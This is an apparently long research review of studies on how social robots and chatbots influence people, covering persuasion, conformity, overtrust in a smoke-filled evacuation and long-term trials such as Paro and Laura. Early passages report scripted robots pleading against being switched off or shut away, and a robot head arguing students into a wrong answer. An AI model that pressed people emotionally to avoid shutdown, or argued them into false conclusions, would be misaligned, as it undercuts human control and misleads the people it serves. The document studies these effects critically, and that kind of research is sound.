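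How firmly the experimenter asks also seems to matter. Bartneck's players were ordered to switch the robot off and all of them did, while Horstmann's participants were only given permission. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bartneck and others repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. Every participant followed the instructions up to the highest voltage, despite feeling compassion for the robot. These experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but they suggest that a plea works best when nobody in charge insists on the opposite.

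A robot's ability to change people's minds by protesting may sometimes be desirable. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz studied displays of protest and distress to learn whether a robot could talk its operator out of an unethical order.

### Robovie in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues examined how children judge the treatment of a robot that protests in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012). Thirty children in each of three age groups (9, 12 and 15) met Robovie, a wheeled humanoid with two arms and movable eyes, controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral, asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave, and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie it was no longer needed and would have to go into the closet. Robovie objected that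 this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and as she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of the dark.

When Kahn and colleagues interviewed the children straight afterwards, 54% objected to shutting Robovie away, while 98% objected to shutting away a person in a similar situation and none objected to shutting away a broom. Only 37% of the 15-year-olds objected to shutting the robot away, compared with 57% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds.

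Kahn and colleagues counted an objection as moral only if the child also thought the act would be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave fairness or harm as the reason. By this stricter standard, 31% of children objected on Robovie's behalf and 74% on a person's. Most children saw nothing wrong with owning or selling the robot, although 60% believed it had feelings.

During the scene, no more than 4% of the children spoke up. More than half looked at the first experimenter, perhaps to gauge her reaction. Children seldom challenge an adult in her own laboratory, so their silence doesn't show that they didn't care. It does mean that the study measured their judgements rather than their willingness to act on them.

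The protest may not have caused those judgements. Every child saw it, and Robovie had argued that it was being mistreated only minutes before the interviewer asked about its treatment. A quarter of an hour of friendly contact, or the interruption of an unfinished game, might have been enough to make children object. A comparison group that saw Robovie leave without protesting would have helped to separate these possibilities.

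Most of the children also thought Robovie was more capable than it was. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% disagreed. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how children might treat a robot that could really hold such a conversation than of how they treated the robots of 2012.

### A group of robots that gives wrong answers

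Pleas appeal to people's sympathy, but groups can also influence people without asking for anything. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed volunteers a line and asked which of three others had the same length. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, volunteers went along with them about a third of the time.

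Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with 60 adults. Twenty answered alone, 20 after three human actors, and 20 after three small humanoid robots. The actors and the robots gave wrong answers in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, adults made more mistakes after the human actors than when alone, but not after the robots. This is a problem for the strong version of "computers as social actors", the claim that people apply social rules to machines automatically. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect conformity of ordinary strength, since the human actors had an effect. However, the adults may have thought the robots were too small to count as equals, or doubted how well the robots could see.

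The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at their school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse than those alone, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Each round had two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time.

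Vollmer and colleagues dismissed the idea that the robots' novelty had merely distracted the children, because the children's accuracy held up in the other rounds. But the robots gave correct answers in those rounds, so a distracted child could have copied them. The 74% is better evidence that the robots influenced the children. However, an adult had brought the robots into the school and asked them for their answers, so the children may have assumed that the robots knew what they were doing. The researchers acknowledged this and pointed out that robots outside the laboratory will also usually belong to somebody with authority. The study didn't test children alongside human actors, so it doesn't show whether children follow robots as readily as they follow each other.

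*Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* summarizes other studies of adults, which have produced mixed results. Children's own accounts are also unreliable. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study in a school, a Nao robot made unusual movements during an imitation game. Most children said afterwards that they had copied it, but the videos showed they had done so less than they claimed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right.

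### Emotional appeals and robots in charge

At the University of Toronto, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat tested which kinds of appeal work best. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), 200 people estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar after hearing suggestions from two competing robots. The robots used ten strategies, ranging from politeness to insults. U of T Engineering reported that Saunderson expected a logical appeal to work best. In that approach, the robot pointed at the jar as if counting and claimed that its vision system had detected a certain number. An emotional appeal did slightly better. The robot clutched its hands to its chest and said it would be happy if the person used its guess, and some participants responded with "oohs" and "awws".

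The study tested ten strategies with 200 people, so the ranking was only a rough guide, and the researchers called the study exploratory. In their more focused follow-up, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022), one robot made an emotional or a logical appeal while another behaved neutrally. The emotional appeal influenced people significantly more than the logical appeal or the neutral behaviour. Novelty alone can't explain the difference, because both robots were equally new to people.

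People may have doubted the claim about the vision system, in which case the emotional robot won partly because the logical one was unconvincing. Someone who has no idea how many jelly beans are in a jar also loses little by adopting a robot's number, and may do so as a small kindness. The result doesn't show that the same words would influence a decision about medicine or money.

Robots seem to be less persuasive when they act with authority. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the humanoid robot Pepper try to change 32 participants' answers in difficult memory and attention tasks. Pepper was the experimenter for some participants, and for others it assisted Saunderson, who was the experimenter. It was more persuasive as the assistant than as the experimenter, and more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it imposed penalties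 for wrong ones.

In U of T Engineering's *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it. The resistance seemed strongest among men. But Saunderson, a human scientist, introduced the helper robot, while participants who met the robot in charge dealt with no one else. Some of the helper's influence may therefore have come from trust in Saunderson. Adding a third group that met a helper robot with no human present could have tested this.

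The evidence on authority is also mixed. In *Authoritative Robots*, people complied more with a robot's requests when its behaviour implied an authoritative presence, even though they perceived less authority in the robot.

A robot's influence can also protect people. *Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) found that young adults took fewer risks when a robot discouraged risk-taking.

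### Following a robot through smoke

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its competence warrants. The best-known demonstration is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot guided each of 26 volunteers to a conference room, performing badly for half of them. While each volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

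According to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), when the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke, lit with red lights and pointing with white "arms" towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, although the researchers had expected people to ignore it after it had proved unreliable.

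The team tried other ways of discrediting the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only one that worked was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This robot had lights and pointers but little that resembled human expression. People still overtrusted it, so removing a robot's face will not by itself prevent overtrust. The researchers did not compare an expressive robot with an expressionless one, so it is unknown whether a face would make overtrust worse.

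It is also unclear how much the volunteers trusted the robot. Robinette and colleagues suggested that the volunteers may not have felt in real danger, may have followed out of politeness, or may have thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. They may also have treated the robot as they would any emergency sign, assuming that whoever ran the building had put it there for a reason. Comparing the robot with an illuminated arrow on a stand would have helped to test this.

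The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Topoglu and colleagues, in which Pepper lost influence after it began to talk nonsense. The results may differ because Pepper made its mistakes while giving advice, whereas the rescue robot made most of its mistakes earlier, in a different task. People may overlook a machine's past errors if its current instructions seem sensible, particularly when they have to decide quickly.

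### Robots that argue fluently

No one appears to have published a repeat of the fire experiment using a robot run by a language model. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of research on such robots, concludes that language models often make overtrust worse. They can produce false statements and inconsistent reasoning in the same confident tone as correct answers, so users get little warning. The review identifies this as a challenge for the field but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

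In the closest experiment, 22 secondary school students solved a geometry problem with Furhat, a scripted robot head (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*). They knew this kind of problem from class, and all of them produced evidence for the correct solution. Furhat then proposed a wrong solution and argued for it. Three students agreed immediately, another 11 agreed after a debate, and eight did not agree.

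Fourteen out of 22 is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 80%. It also isn't clear that the robot's body or face had much to do with the result. The researchers gave Furhat neutral wording, tone and expressions so that it would persuade only by argument. They suggest that the lack of any sign of doubt may have made the wrong solution seem more objective. If so, a robot whose expression showed doubt when its information was unreliable would mislead fewer students. But the study didn't compare the robot with a printed solution or an ordinary chatbot, which might have persuaded just as many students.

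### A human-like adviser and the sense of risk

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested whether a chatbot's human-like design changes how risky its advice seems. The researchers analysed responses from 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, who had asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a code number, and wrote in a warm or machine-like style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

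The warm style made the chatbot seem slightly more human, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added about 0.20 points, and the name had practically no effect. None of the three significantly changed trust. Roughly 630 people saw each version of each feature, which by the rule of thumb given earlier gave the experiment a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.16, so any average effect of these features on trust is probably slight.

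People who personally found the chatbot more human did trust it more. Reani and colleagues used this link to estimate how human-likeness might affect perceived risk through trust in the chatbot's competence:

*indirect effect = a × b*

Here *a* is the increase in trust that goes with one extra point of human-likeness, and *b* is the change in perceived risk that goes with one extra point of trust. For people who knew little about finance, *a* was about 0.26 and *b* about −0.35, so each extra point of human-likeness went with a drop of about 0.09 points in perceived risk through higher trust (the indirect effect). For people who knew a lot about finance, the indirect effect was smaller (−0.06), and a direct link in the opposite direction (+0.16) outweighed it, so they saw more risk when the chatbot seemed more human.

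The researchers interpret the first result as a sign that human-like advisers could make inexperienced investors less cautious. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers varied the chatbot's design, not how human it seemed to each person. People who already trust chatbots may be quicker to describe them as human, and some people give high ratings to everything. Across the whole sample, people who found the chatbot more human rated the recommendation as slightly riskier. Nobody had to invest any money, so the study measured how risky the recommendation seemed to participants, not whether they would follow it.

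### Expression, novelty, politeness and the experimenter

The clearest evidence that expression changes what people do comes from the robot's plea in Horstmann's experiment and the robot's emotional appeal in Saunderson and Nejat's. Within each experiment, the setting was the same for everyone and the robots were equally unfamiliar, so neither novelty nor trust in the experimenter can explain the difference in behavior by itself. The plea in Horstmann's experiment increased the share of people who left the robot on by 28 percentage points. Nobody tested a calm request, so the expression of fear may account for all of that increase or only a small part.

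Politeness is harder to separate from expression because, according to Reeves and Nass, social cues work partly through politeness. People who left Nao on because it asked them to may have been polite rather than moved. The distinction may not matter much to a designer or a regulator, since the request worked in either case.

Trust in the experimenter probably matters most when the machine gives information or directions. It could explain much of what happened in the smoke-filled hallway and some of the children's conformity. The financial chatbot study is consistent with this, since a face and a name had little effect on trust when the researchers varied them directly. Outside the laboratory, people may similarly trust a robot because they trust the hospital, school or bank that provides it.

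The effect of novelty remains the largest unknown, because nearly all of these people met the machine only once. Novelty can strengthen a plea even when it can't explain the whole effect, as the long hesitation after Nao's unexpected outburst suggests. Horstmann and colleagues proposed a study in which people switch a robot off after every interaction. People who repeatedly hear the same frightened objection may soon stop hesitating, or may find it harder each time to switch the robot off.

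## Trials lasting weeks or months: does the effect last, and does it help?

Liking a machine, continuing to use it and benefiting from it are separate outcomes. In several trials lasting weeks or months, a machine improved one without improving another.

Long trials are rare. *Grasping the complexity of UX in the Long-term*, a review of research on embodied conversational agents, found 147 publications. Of these, 13 evaluated the user's experience, and only three did so over time. Researchers disagree about what counts as long. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* adopts the definition that long-term interaction begins when the novelty effect wears off, and found four papers on long-term engagement by that standard.

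### Laura, the exercise adviser

Bickmore and Picard ran one of the first long trials of an animated character. They recruited 101 people who wanted to exercise more, mostly young adults, and randomly divided them into three groups for a month. Everyone received a pedometer, recorded their activity on a home computer every day, and saw progress charts and pages of advice about walking. Two of the groups also talked to Laura, an animated adviser, for about ten minutes a day about their progress and whatever was stopping them from exercising.

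With one of these groups, Laura kept to business. With the other, the character used every technique for building a relationship that Bickmore and Picard had found in research on human friendships and therapy:

- Laura made small talk and jokes, and addressed the user as a friend would.
- If a user reported feeling unwell, Laura said "I'm sorry to hear that" and asked for more.
- The program stored what users told it, such as that they liked exercising with a friend, and brought it up in later sessions.
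- Laura asked when they would talk again, and sometimes talked about how the two of them were getting on.
- On the screen, Laura appeared closer and used livelier gestures and expressions.

Bickmore and Picard phased these techniques in over the first seven conversations, because the relationship between a therapist and a client tends to settle by about the seventh session. They measured the result with a questionnaire on the working alliance, a psychotherapy term for how far helper and client share a bond and agree on goals and tasks. They adjusted some statements so that people who knew a computer understands nothing could still answer honestly.

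| Measure | No Laura | Businesslike Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond on day 7 (1 to 7) | – | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond on day 27 (1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose a sentimental farewell, day 30 | – | 35% | 69% |
| Minutes of activity a day, days 22 to 30 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Steps a day, days 22 to 30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
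| Minutes of activity a day, two weeks after the end | 27 | 34 | 32 |

People who talked to the relational Laura reported a stronger bond, liked the character more and were more eager to continue working with it, but they did not agree more with Laura about goals or tasks. At the end of the last conversation, the menu of replies included "Bye." and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you." About twice as many people in the relational group chose the second.

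The evidence for the bond is weaker than the evidence for the farewell. Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value of a result in that direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the difference in the bond on day 7 would not have been significant. The paper reports test statistics of 1.75 for day 7 and 2.26 for day 27, but a simple comparison of its averages and spreads gives about 0.9 and 1.2, too low to be significant on either kind of test. The reason for the discrepancy isn't clear.

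The difference in farewells passes either test, and it comes from a choice people made rather than a rating. It may not measure affection, though, because a bare "Bye." would have been rude after a month of friendly chat but was a normal way to end a businesslike conversation.

None of this made people more active. The three groups did about the same amount of exercise, and the relational Laura's users took slightly fewer steps than the businesslike Laura's users. Bickmore and Picard report that all three groups became more active during the month, based on a rise in the number of days with over half an hour of exercise. However, daily minutes of activity did not rise in any group between the first week and the last. The last period covered nine days, so part of the increase in active days may be an artefact if the researchers did not scale the count down to a week.

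After the trial began, the researchers found that many participants were already exercising for half an hour a day, so they repeated the analysis for the 45 or so least active people. By the end, those in this subgroup who had talked to either version of Laura exercised for more than half an hour on 5.7 days a week, compared with 3.4 for those who had not. This is the trial's only sign of a benefit, and it is doubtful because the researchers chose the subgroup afterwards. They also chose it partly by how active people were in the first week with Laura, so the groups were no longer strictly random. Even if the benefit is real, it came from having a daily adviser who set goals and asked about them, since the result includes people who talked to the businesslike Laura.

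The gains did not last. Two weeks after the conversations stopped, 63% of those who had finished the trial were no more active than before it, and activity fell most steeply in the relational group. Bickmore and Picard point out that people often relapse in this way after seeing a human counsellor, and suggest ending the sessions gradually.

They offer several explanations for why the closer bond did not lead to more exercise. A bond may not help much unless the adviser and the client also agree on what to do. The trial may have been too small, since they had calculated that they needed 90 inactive participants and only 41 finished. A month is also a short time in which to change a habit. Repetition may also have played a part. Although the dialogues varied from day to day, most of the people interviewed found them repetitive at some point. One had been eager to do whatever Laura asked while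 every response seemed new, but could later predict what was coming.

Later trials of similar characters have had mixed results. The review *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change* describes one in which 21 older adults used a version of Laura's program for two months and became more active but not significantly less lonely. *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection* concludes from a more recent trial that such characters can work but need further development.

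### Keeping people talking

Laura's users had complained of repetition, so Bickmore's group, by then at Northeastern University, tested whether variety would make people return more often. They set up a standing panel of people aged 55 or over, who could talk every day at home to an animated exercise counsellor called Karen. Participants earned a dollar for each day they talked to Karen, and pedometers recorded their steps.

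In the first experiment, 24 people started with one of two versions of Karen, and after two to five months those who remained switched to the other for another four months. One version used the same wording, order of topics and background every day. The other picked at random from five conversation structures, five backgrounds and several wordings of each line. People talked to the varied Karen more often, and more of them said they very much wanted to continue. But they walked an estimated 848 more steps a day with the unchanging version, although this advantage shrank over time.

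In the second experiment, Karen told 26 people a series of stories. Half heard the stories as events from Karen's own life, and the other half as events from a friend's life. Those who heard about Karen's own life enjoyed the stories more and came back more often. They did not rate Karen as more dishonest, although an animated character has no past. They also walked less than the other group.

Both changes increased use of the program but reduced walking, the behaviour it was meant to promote. The researchers suggested that identical feedback every day might be better for forming a habit, or that people took a more entertaining counsellor less seriously. The differences in walking may also have had nothing to do with Karen. The story experiment compared 13 people with 13 others, who may have had different habits to begin with. The experiment on variety is more convincing because most people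 tried both versions. However, 14 of the 24 began with the unchanging one, and everyone walked less as the months passed, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the version from the effect of time. The experiments are too small to prove that variety does harm, but they do not support the common assumption that people who use a health program more will benefit more from it.

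A physical robot may also prolong use. Cory Kidd, a doctoral student at MIT, built a weight-loss coach called Autom, a touch screen with a robotic head whose eyes followed the user. He gave it to 15 people at home, gave another 15 the same touch screen without the head, and gave a third group of 15 a paper diary. All three groups were asked to record what they ate every day for four weeks, and could continue for two more. On average, people used the robot for 51 days, the screen for 36 and the paper for 27. They also reported a stronger working alliance with the robot than with the screen. The comparison with the screen suggests that the head itself made people persist. But these results measure use, and are weak evidence of how much weight people lost.

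People do not necessarily need sympathy to keep using a program. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* describes how the researchers used their own stress-management chatbot for four weeks. They grew frustrated because they kept logging their moods and the chatbot did nothing noticeable with the information. They rarely wished for more empathy, but they wanted signs that the chatbot was using what they told it, such as a reference to something they had said before. These were a few designers testing their own product, so their account is only a source of ideas. The distinction between sympathy and memory also matters for Laura, because the relational version both expressed sympathy and remembered what people had told it, and the trial could not separate the two.

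Even when people use a program voluntarily, they tend to stop within months. *SOMA*, a paper on governing digital health advice, cites an analysis of a conversational agent for people with chronic pain, in which the median user stayed for 51 days.

### When the novelty wears off

The novelty effect is easiest to see when people are free to ignore a machine. Takayuki Kanda and his colleagues left the humanoid robot Robovie in a Japanese elementary school for two weeks. As Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction*, most of the children lost interest after the first week. Those who kept talking to Robovie improved their English, but they may already have been keener on English. In a later trial, the researchers had Robovie reveal new behaviours over time and confide in the children, and interest held up better after the second week.

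Adults lose interest as well. Maartje de Graaf and two colleagues in the Netherlands placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or abandoned them why. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, but must be useful for them to keep it. If so, an appealing face helps mainly at the beginning.

Leite's team tested whether empathy could prevent this decline. Their robot, the cat-like iCat, had a movable face and played chess with children at a Portuguese school. In an earlier study, its expressions had reflected only how well the robot was doing in the game. Over five sessions, the children paid less attention to it and felt less strongly that they and the robot affected each other.

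For the new study, the team gave the iCat different behaviours. The program estimated from the child's face and the state of the game whether the child was feeling good or bad, and matched the robot's expression to that. If the child seemed unhappy, the robot could offer a hint, encourage the child or deliberately play a bad move. It also greeted the child by name and mentioned the results of earlier games. Sixteen children aged eight or nine played one game a week for five weeks. Their ratings of the robot's presence, helpfulness and ability to hold their interest were about the same in the last week as in the first.

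The contrast with the earlier study fits the blackjack experiment by Brave and his colleagues, in which people warmed only to emotion about their own cards. But the contrast is weak evidence that empathy overcame the novelty effect. All the children in the new study met the same robot, so the comparison is between different children at different times. With only 16 children, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. Many ratings were also at the top of the scale. For instance, all 16 children gave the highest rating when asked whether the robot accepted them for who they were. Leite and colleagues acknowledge that children often tell adults what they think the adults want to hear.

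The ratings measure liking. The study had no good measure of the other two outcomes, because the children played at scheduled times rather than choosing whether to play again, and nobody tested whether their chess improved. In interviews, the children said they liked praise most of the kinds of support the robot gave. They liked practical help least, partly because they took the robot's deliberate bad moves for mistakes. One boy could not understand why the iCat had let him capture its queen.

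### A month at home with an autistic child

The next trial measured a benefit directly, away from the robot. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018), Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues gave a robot to the families of 12 children with autism spectrum disorder, aged six to 12, for 30 days. The robot was a prototype of Jibo, a small tabletop machine that has animated eyes and can turn its head and body. For half an hour a day, the child and a parent or grandparent played games with it on a touch screen, such as guessing what a character in a story was feeling.

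The robot used its gaze to help the child practise joint attention, the ability to share interest in something with another person, which many autistic children find hard. When the child looked at the robot, it turned towards the screen. Once the child had looked at the screen too, the robot turned towards the adult to encourage the child to look there as well. The games became harder or easier depending on how well the child did.

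Families kept using the system, completing an average of 23 sessions. The children played for about 27 minutes per session in the first five sessions and 25 in the last five. Use held up better than it has with most robots, but the parents had agreed to run the sessions, so these figures don't show that the children would have chosen to play on their own.

To find out whether the skill carried over to people, a researcher played with each child without the robot and scored how they responded to prompts, such as a look towards an object. Nine children had usable results at all four points:

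| When | Average joint attention score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot came | 16.9 |
| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.2 |

The score did not rise in the month before the robot arrived, so the children were probably not improving on their own. It then rose by about five points. A month after the robot had gone, about half the gain remained, and the difference from the first day was no longer statistically significant. The parents and grandparents also reported more eye contact and conversation, but they knew about the treatment and had put a lot of work into it.

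This is the most encouraging result for a social robot in this group of trials, because it concerns how children behave towards people. But the trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the robot was responsible. The children may have done better partly because they had taken the test before. Each child also spent half an hour a day playing social games with an adult, which might help with or without a robot. Scassellati and colleagues cite other research that makes a contribution from the robot plausible, but accept that their own trial cannot isolate it. They describe it as a pilot and call for randomised trials. A good comparison would give other families the same games on the same screen, without the robot's head and eyes.

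### Paro and the plush toy

The largest trial of a social robot compared the working robot with the same robot switched off. Paro is a robotic baby seal, about as heavy as a newborn, that moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes sounds when people touch it or speak to it. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. In nine homes, chosen at random, each participant received Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, participants received a Paro with its electronics switched off, which made it a plush toy. The remaining nine homes continued with usual care.

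An assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction and then left the resident to do whatever they liked with it. In earlier trials, a member of staff had usually led the session, so nobody could tell whether residents were responding to the robot or to the company. Moyle's team filmed the residents before and during some of the sessions, and trained coders timed how long they looked at the object, talked, smiled or showed signs of agitation. The table shows how much the scores changed from the 15 minutes before a session to the session itself:

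| Measure | Group | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | Paro | 27.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| | Plush toy | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Pleasure | Paro | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| | Plush toy | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| | Usual care | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Paro's movements and sounds held residents' attention. They looked at the working robot about twice as much as at the toy, and the gap was almost as wide after ten weeks as after one. They also talked somewhat more. But the extra pleasure Paro gave them mostly faded as the novelty wore off. In the first week it gave them much more pleasure than the toy did, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant, and by the tenth Paro's effect on pleasure had fallen by more than half.

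Over the ten weeks, Paro slightly improved residents' mood and reduced their agitation compared with usual care, with effect sizes of 0.2 or less. It was not significantly better than the toy on either measure. Staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous fortnight, and these ratings did not differ between the three groups. Many staff did not complete the forms, which makes that result less reliable. Both agitation results may be right, because a resident can be calmer while with Paro but no less agitated during the rest of the week. Five weeks after the sessions ended, hardly any effect remained.

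A few residents became angry, for example because the seal interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or the assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues attribute the rise in average anger to this small group but do not rule out anger as a side effect.

The results suggest that much of the comfort comes from having something soft to hold, though they do not rule out a small advantage for Paro over the toy. A quarter of an hour of pleasure with Paro is still worth something to a person with dementia, whether or not it has other benefits. The researchers concluded that a toy animal may be enough where money is short, and that Paro should not replace time with staff.

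A companion analysis, *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018), found that sessions with Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and sessions with the toy cost $37.26 more. Staff ratings of agitation, on a scale from 14 to 70, improved by an average of about four points with Paro and three with the toy, which works out to $13.01 per point for Paro and $12.85 for the toy. The analysis rates both as good value compared with group activities or sensory therapies. However, neither improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true cost per point could be far higher.

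### Other evidence on dementia and loneliness

Reviews of smaller trials are more favourable. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* counts seven studies in which Paro significantly improved some aspect of well-being. Three of them found stable or better quality of life, an effect that seemed to develop over seven to ten weeks. That would be the opposite of a novelty effect, and it is plausible if residents need time to get used to the seal. But a count of significant results leaves out the studies that found no significant effect, and few trials of Paro have compared it with a plush toy.

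The same review lists two studies in which Paro reduced loneliness. In one, by Hayley Robinson and her colleagues in New Zealand, the comparison group took part in the care home's normal activities. The sessions with Paro brought residents together and gave them something to talk about, so they may have felt less lonely because of each other. If so, Paro could still be useful in a care home, but it might not reduce loneliness in a person who lives alone.

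Who receives the robot may matter as much as how it behaves. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for dementia, reports a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from ten weeks with Paro. The researchers recommended the robot only for people with low to moderate agitation. If they are right, Paro is least useful for the residents whose carers most need help, and an average over all residents understates the benefit to some of them.

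Some of the measured effects are also hard to call good or bad. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, includes a further study by Moyle's group in which residents wore activity armbands. Step counts fell more among residents with Paro, both by day and at night. Fewer steps at night may mean better rest, but fewer steps by day could mean either that residents were less restless or only that they sat still more.

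### Does an expressive voice make people less lonely?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that varied how expressive a chatbot's voice was. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of three versions. One used only text, one spoke in a neutral, professional manner, and one spoke more expressively, with more emotion in both tone and content. The researchers also assigned people to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

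The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive and harmful use. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, neither change can be attributed to it. The researchers point out that the season or a holiday might explain both.

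In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, and those who used the expressive voice were the least dependent. These differences were very small and faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less than heavy users of text.

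These comparisons are weaker than they look because the researchers adjusted them for how long people talked each day. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the version people used affected how long they talked. Among people who talk for five minutes a day, those using a text chatbot may therefore differ in temperament from those using an expressive voice. The adjusted results also leave out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking longer, which is one of the main worries about expressive design.

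People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end, even after adjusting for how they had started. This held for all three versions, but nobody was randomly assigned to heavy use, so it may not be the cause. Someone having a bad month, for example, might see less of their friends and talk to the chatbot more.

The clearest effect of the random assignment was on how long people used the chatbot. They spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Speech is slower than reading, so the fairest comparison is between the two voices, and people spent about 11% more time with the expressive one. Most people did little more than the five minutes they had agreed to, which suggests that a month of daily conversation did not draw in the average user, although one person averaged 28 minutes a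 day. To learn whether the extra time does people good, researchers would have to compare the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, and add a group with no chatbot.

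## What observers and users report: attachment, children and machines that are switched off

Average trial scores show little about what it is like to be attached to a machine or to lose one. Researchers have to rely on accounts of this from people who watched others with robots or lived with robots themselves.

### Sixty children meet Kismet and Cog

In the summer of 2001 Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at MIT who studies people's relationships with computers, joined Breazeal and Scassellati in introducing 60 children to Kismet and Cog. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, reports that each child spent about 20 minutes with a robot, talked to a researcher about it, and then came back for half an hour with other children. The researchers asked, among other things, whether the robot was alive and whether it could be a friend.

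The paper's abstract gives the children's ages as eight to 13, but several of the children described in the paper were five, six or seven. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) gives the range as five to 13. The difference matters because older children tend to be stricter about what they count as alive.

Most of the children thought the robots were "sort of alive". They could see the power cables, but seemed to care more about whether the robot appeared to want to communicate with them. Mandi, aged nine, compared Kismet with her baby sister and believed that the robot had been born from a stomach. Children took hearing Kismet say their name as proof that it liked them, and when it said somebody else's, they felt hurt and argued about whom it preferred. Eugene, aged eight, kept asking Kismet to say "I love you" and looked close to tears when it stayed silent. A few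 minutes later it made a sound that he took to be those words, and he was intensely relieved.

Some of the older children saw limits to friendship with a robot. Steven, aged 13, thought a robot could be a friend but not a good one, because it has no heart and cannot feel pain.

Both robots kept breaking down. Kismet's microphone sometimes failed, and one of Cog's arms did not work all summer. The children rarely treated these as mechanical faults, even when an adult told them something was broken. They said Kismet was asleep, ill, shy, deaf or too young to understand. Chi, aged six, was sure it was speaking Korean, a language he did not know. Others suggested sign language. Some explanations were painful for the children. Jonathan, an eight-year-old whose older brothers bullied him, concluded that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better.

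Two boys shouted at Kismet and forced objects into its mouth. Turkle and colleagues interpret this, like the other children's patience and excuses, as a way of persisting with a social partner. That may be right, but a boy who tells a robot to eat a pen could also be playing roughly with a toy. If both kindness and aggression are taken as signs of a relationship, very little a child does could be evidence against one.

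### Showing children how Cog worked

Scassellati did not want children to leave the laboratory believing that Cog was alive. After 30 children had played with the robot, he showed them the computers that ran it and the screens that displayed what its cameras saw, and let them control its movements. The team had expected this to weaken the children's sense that Cog had a mind, but saw very little effect.

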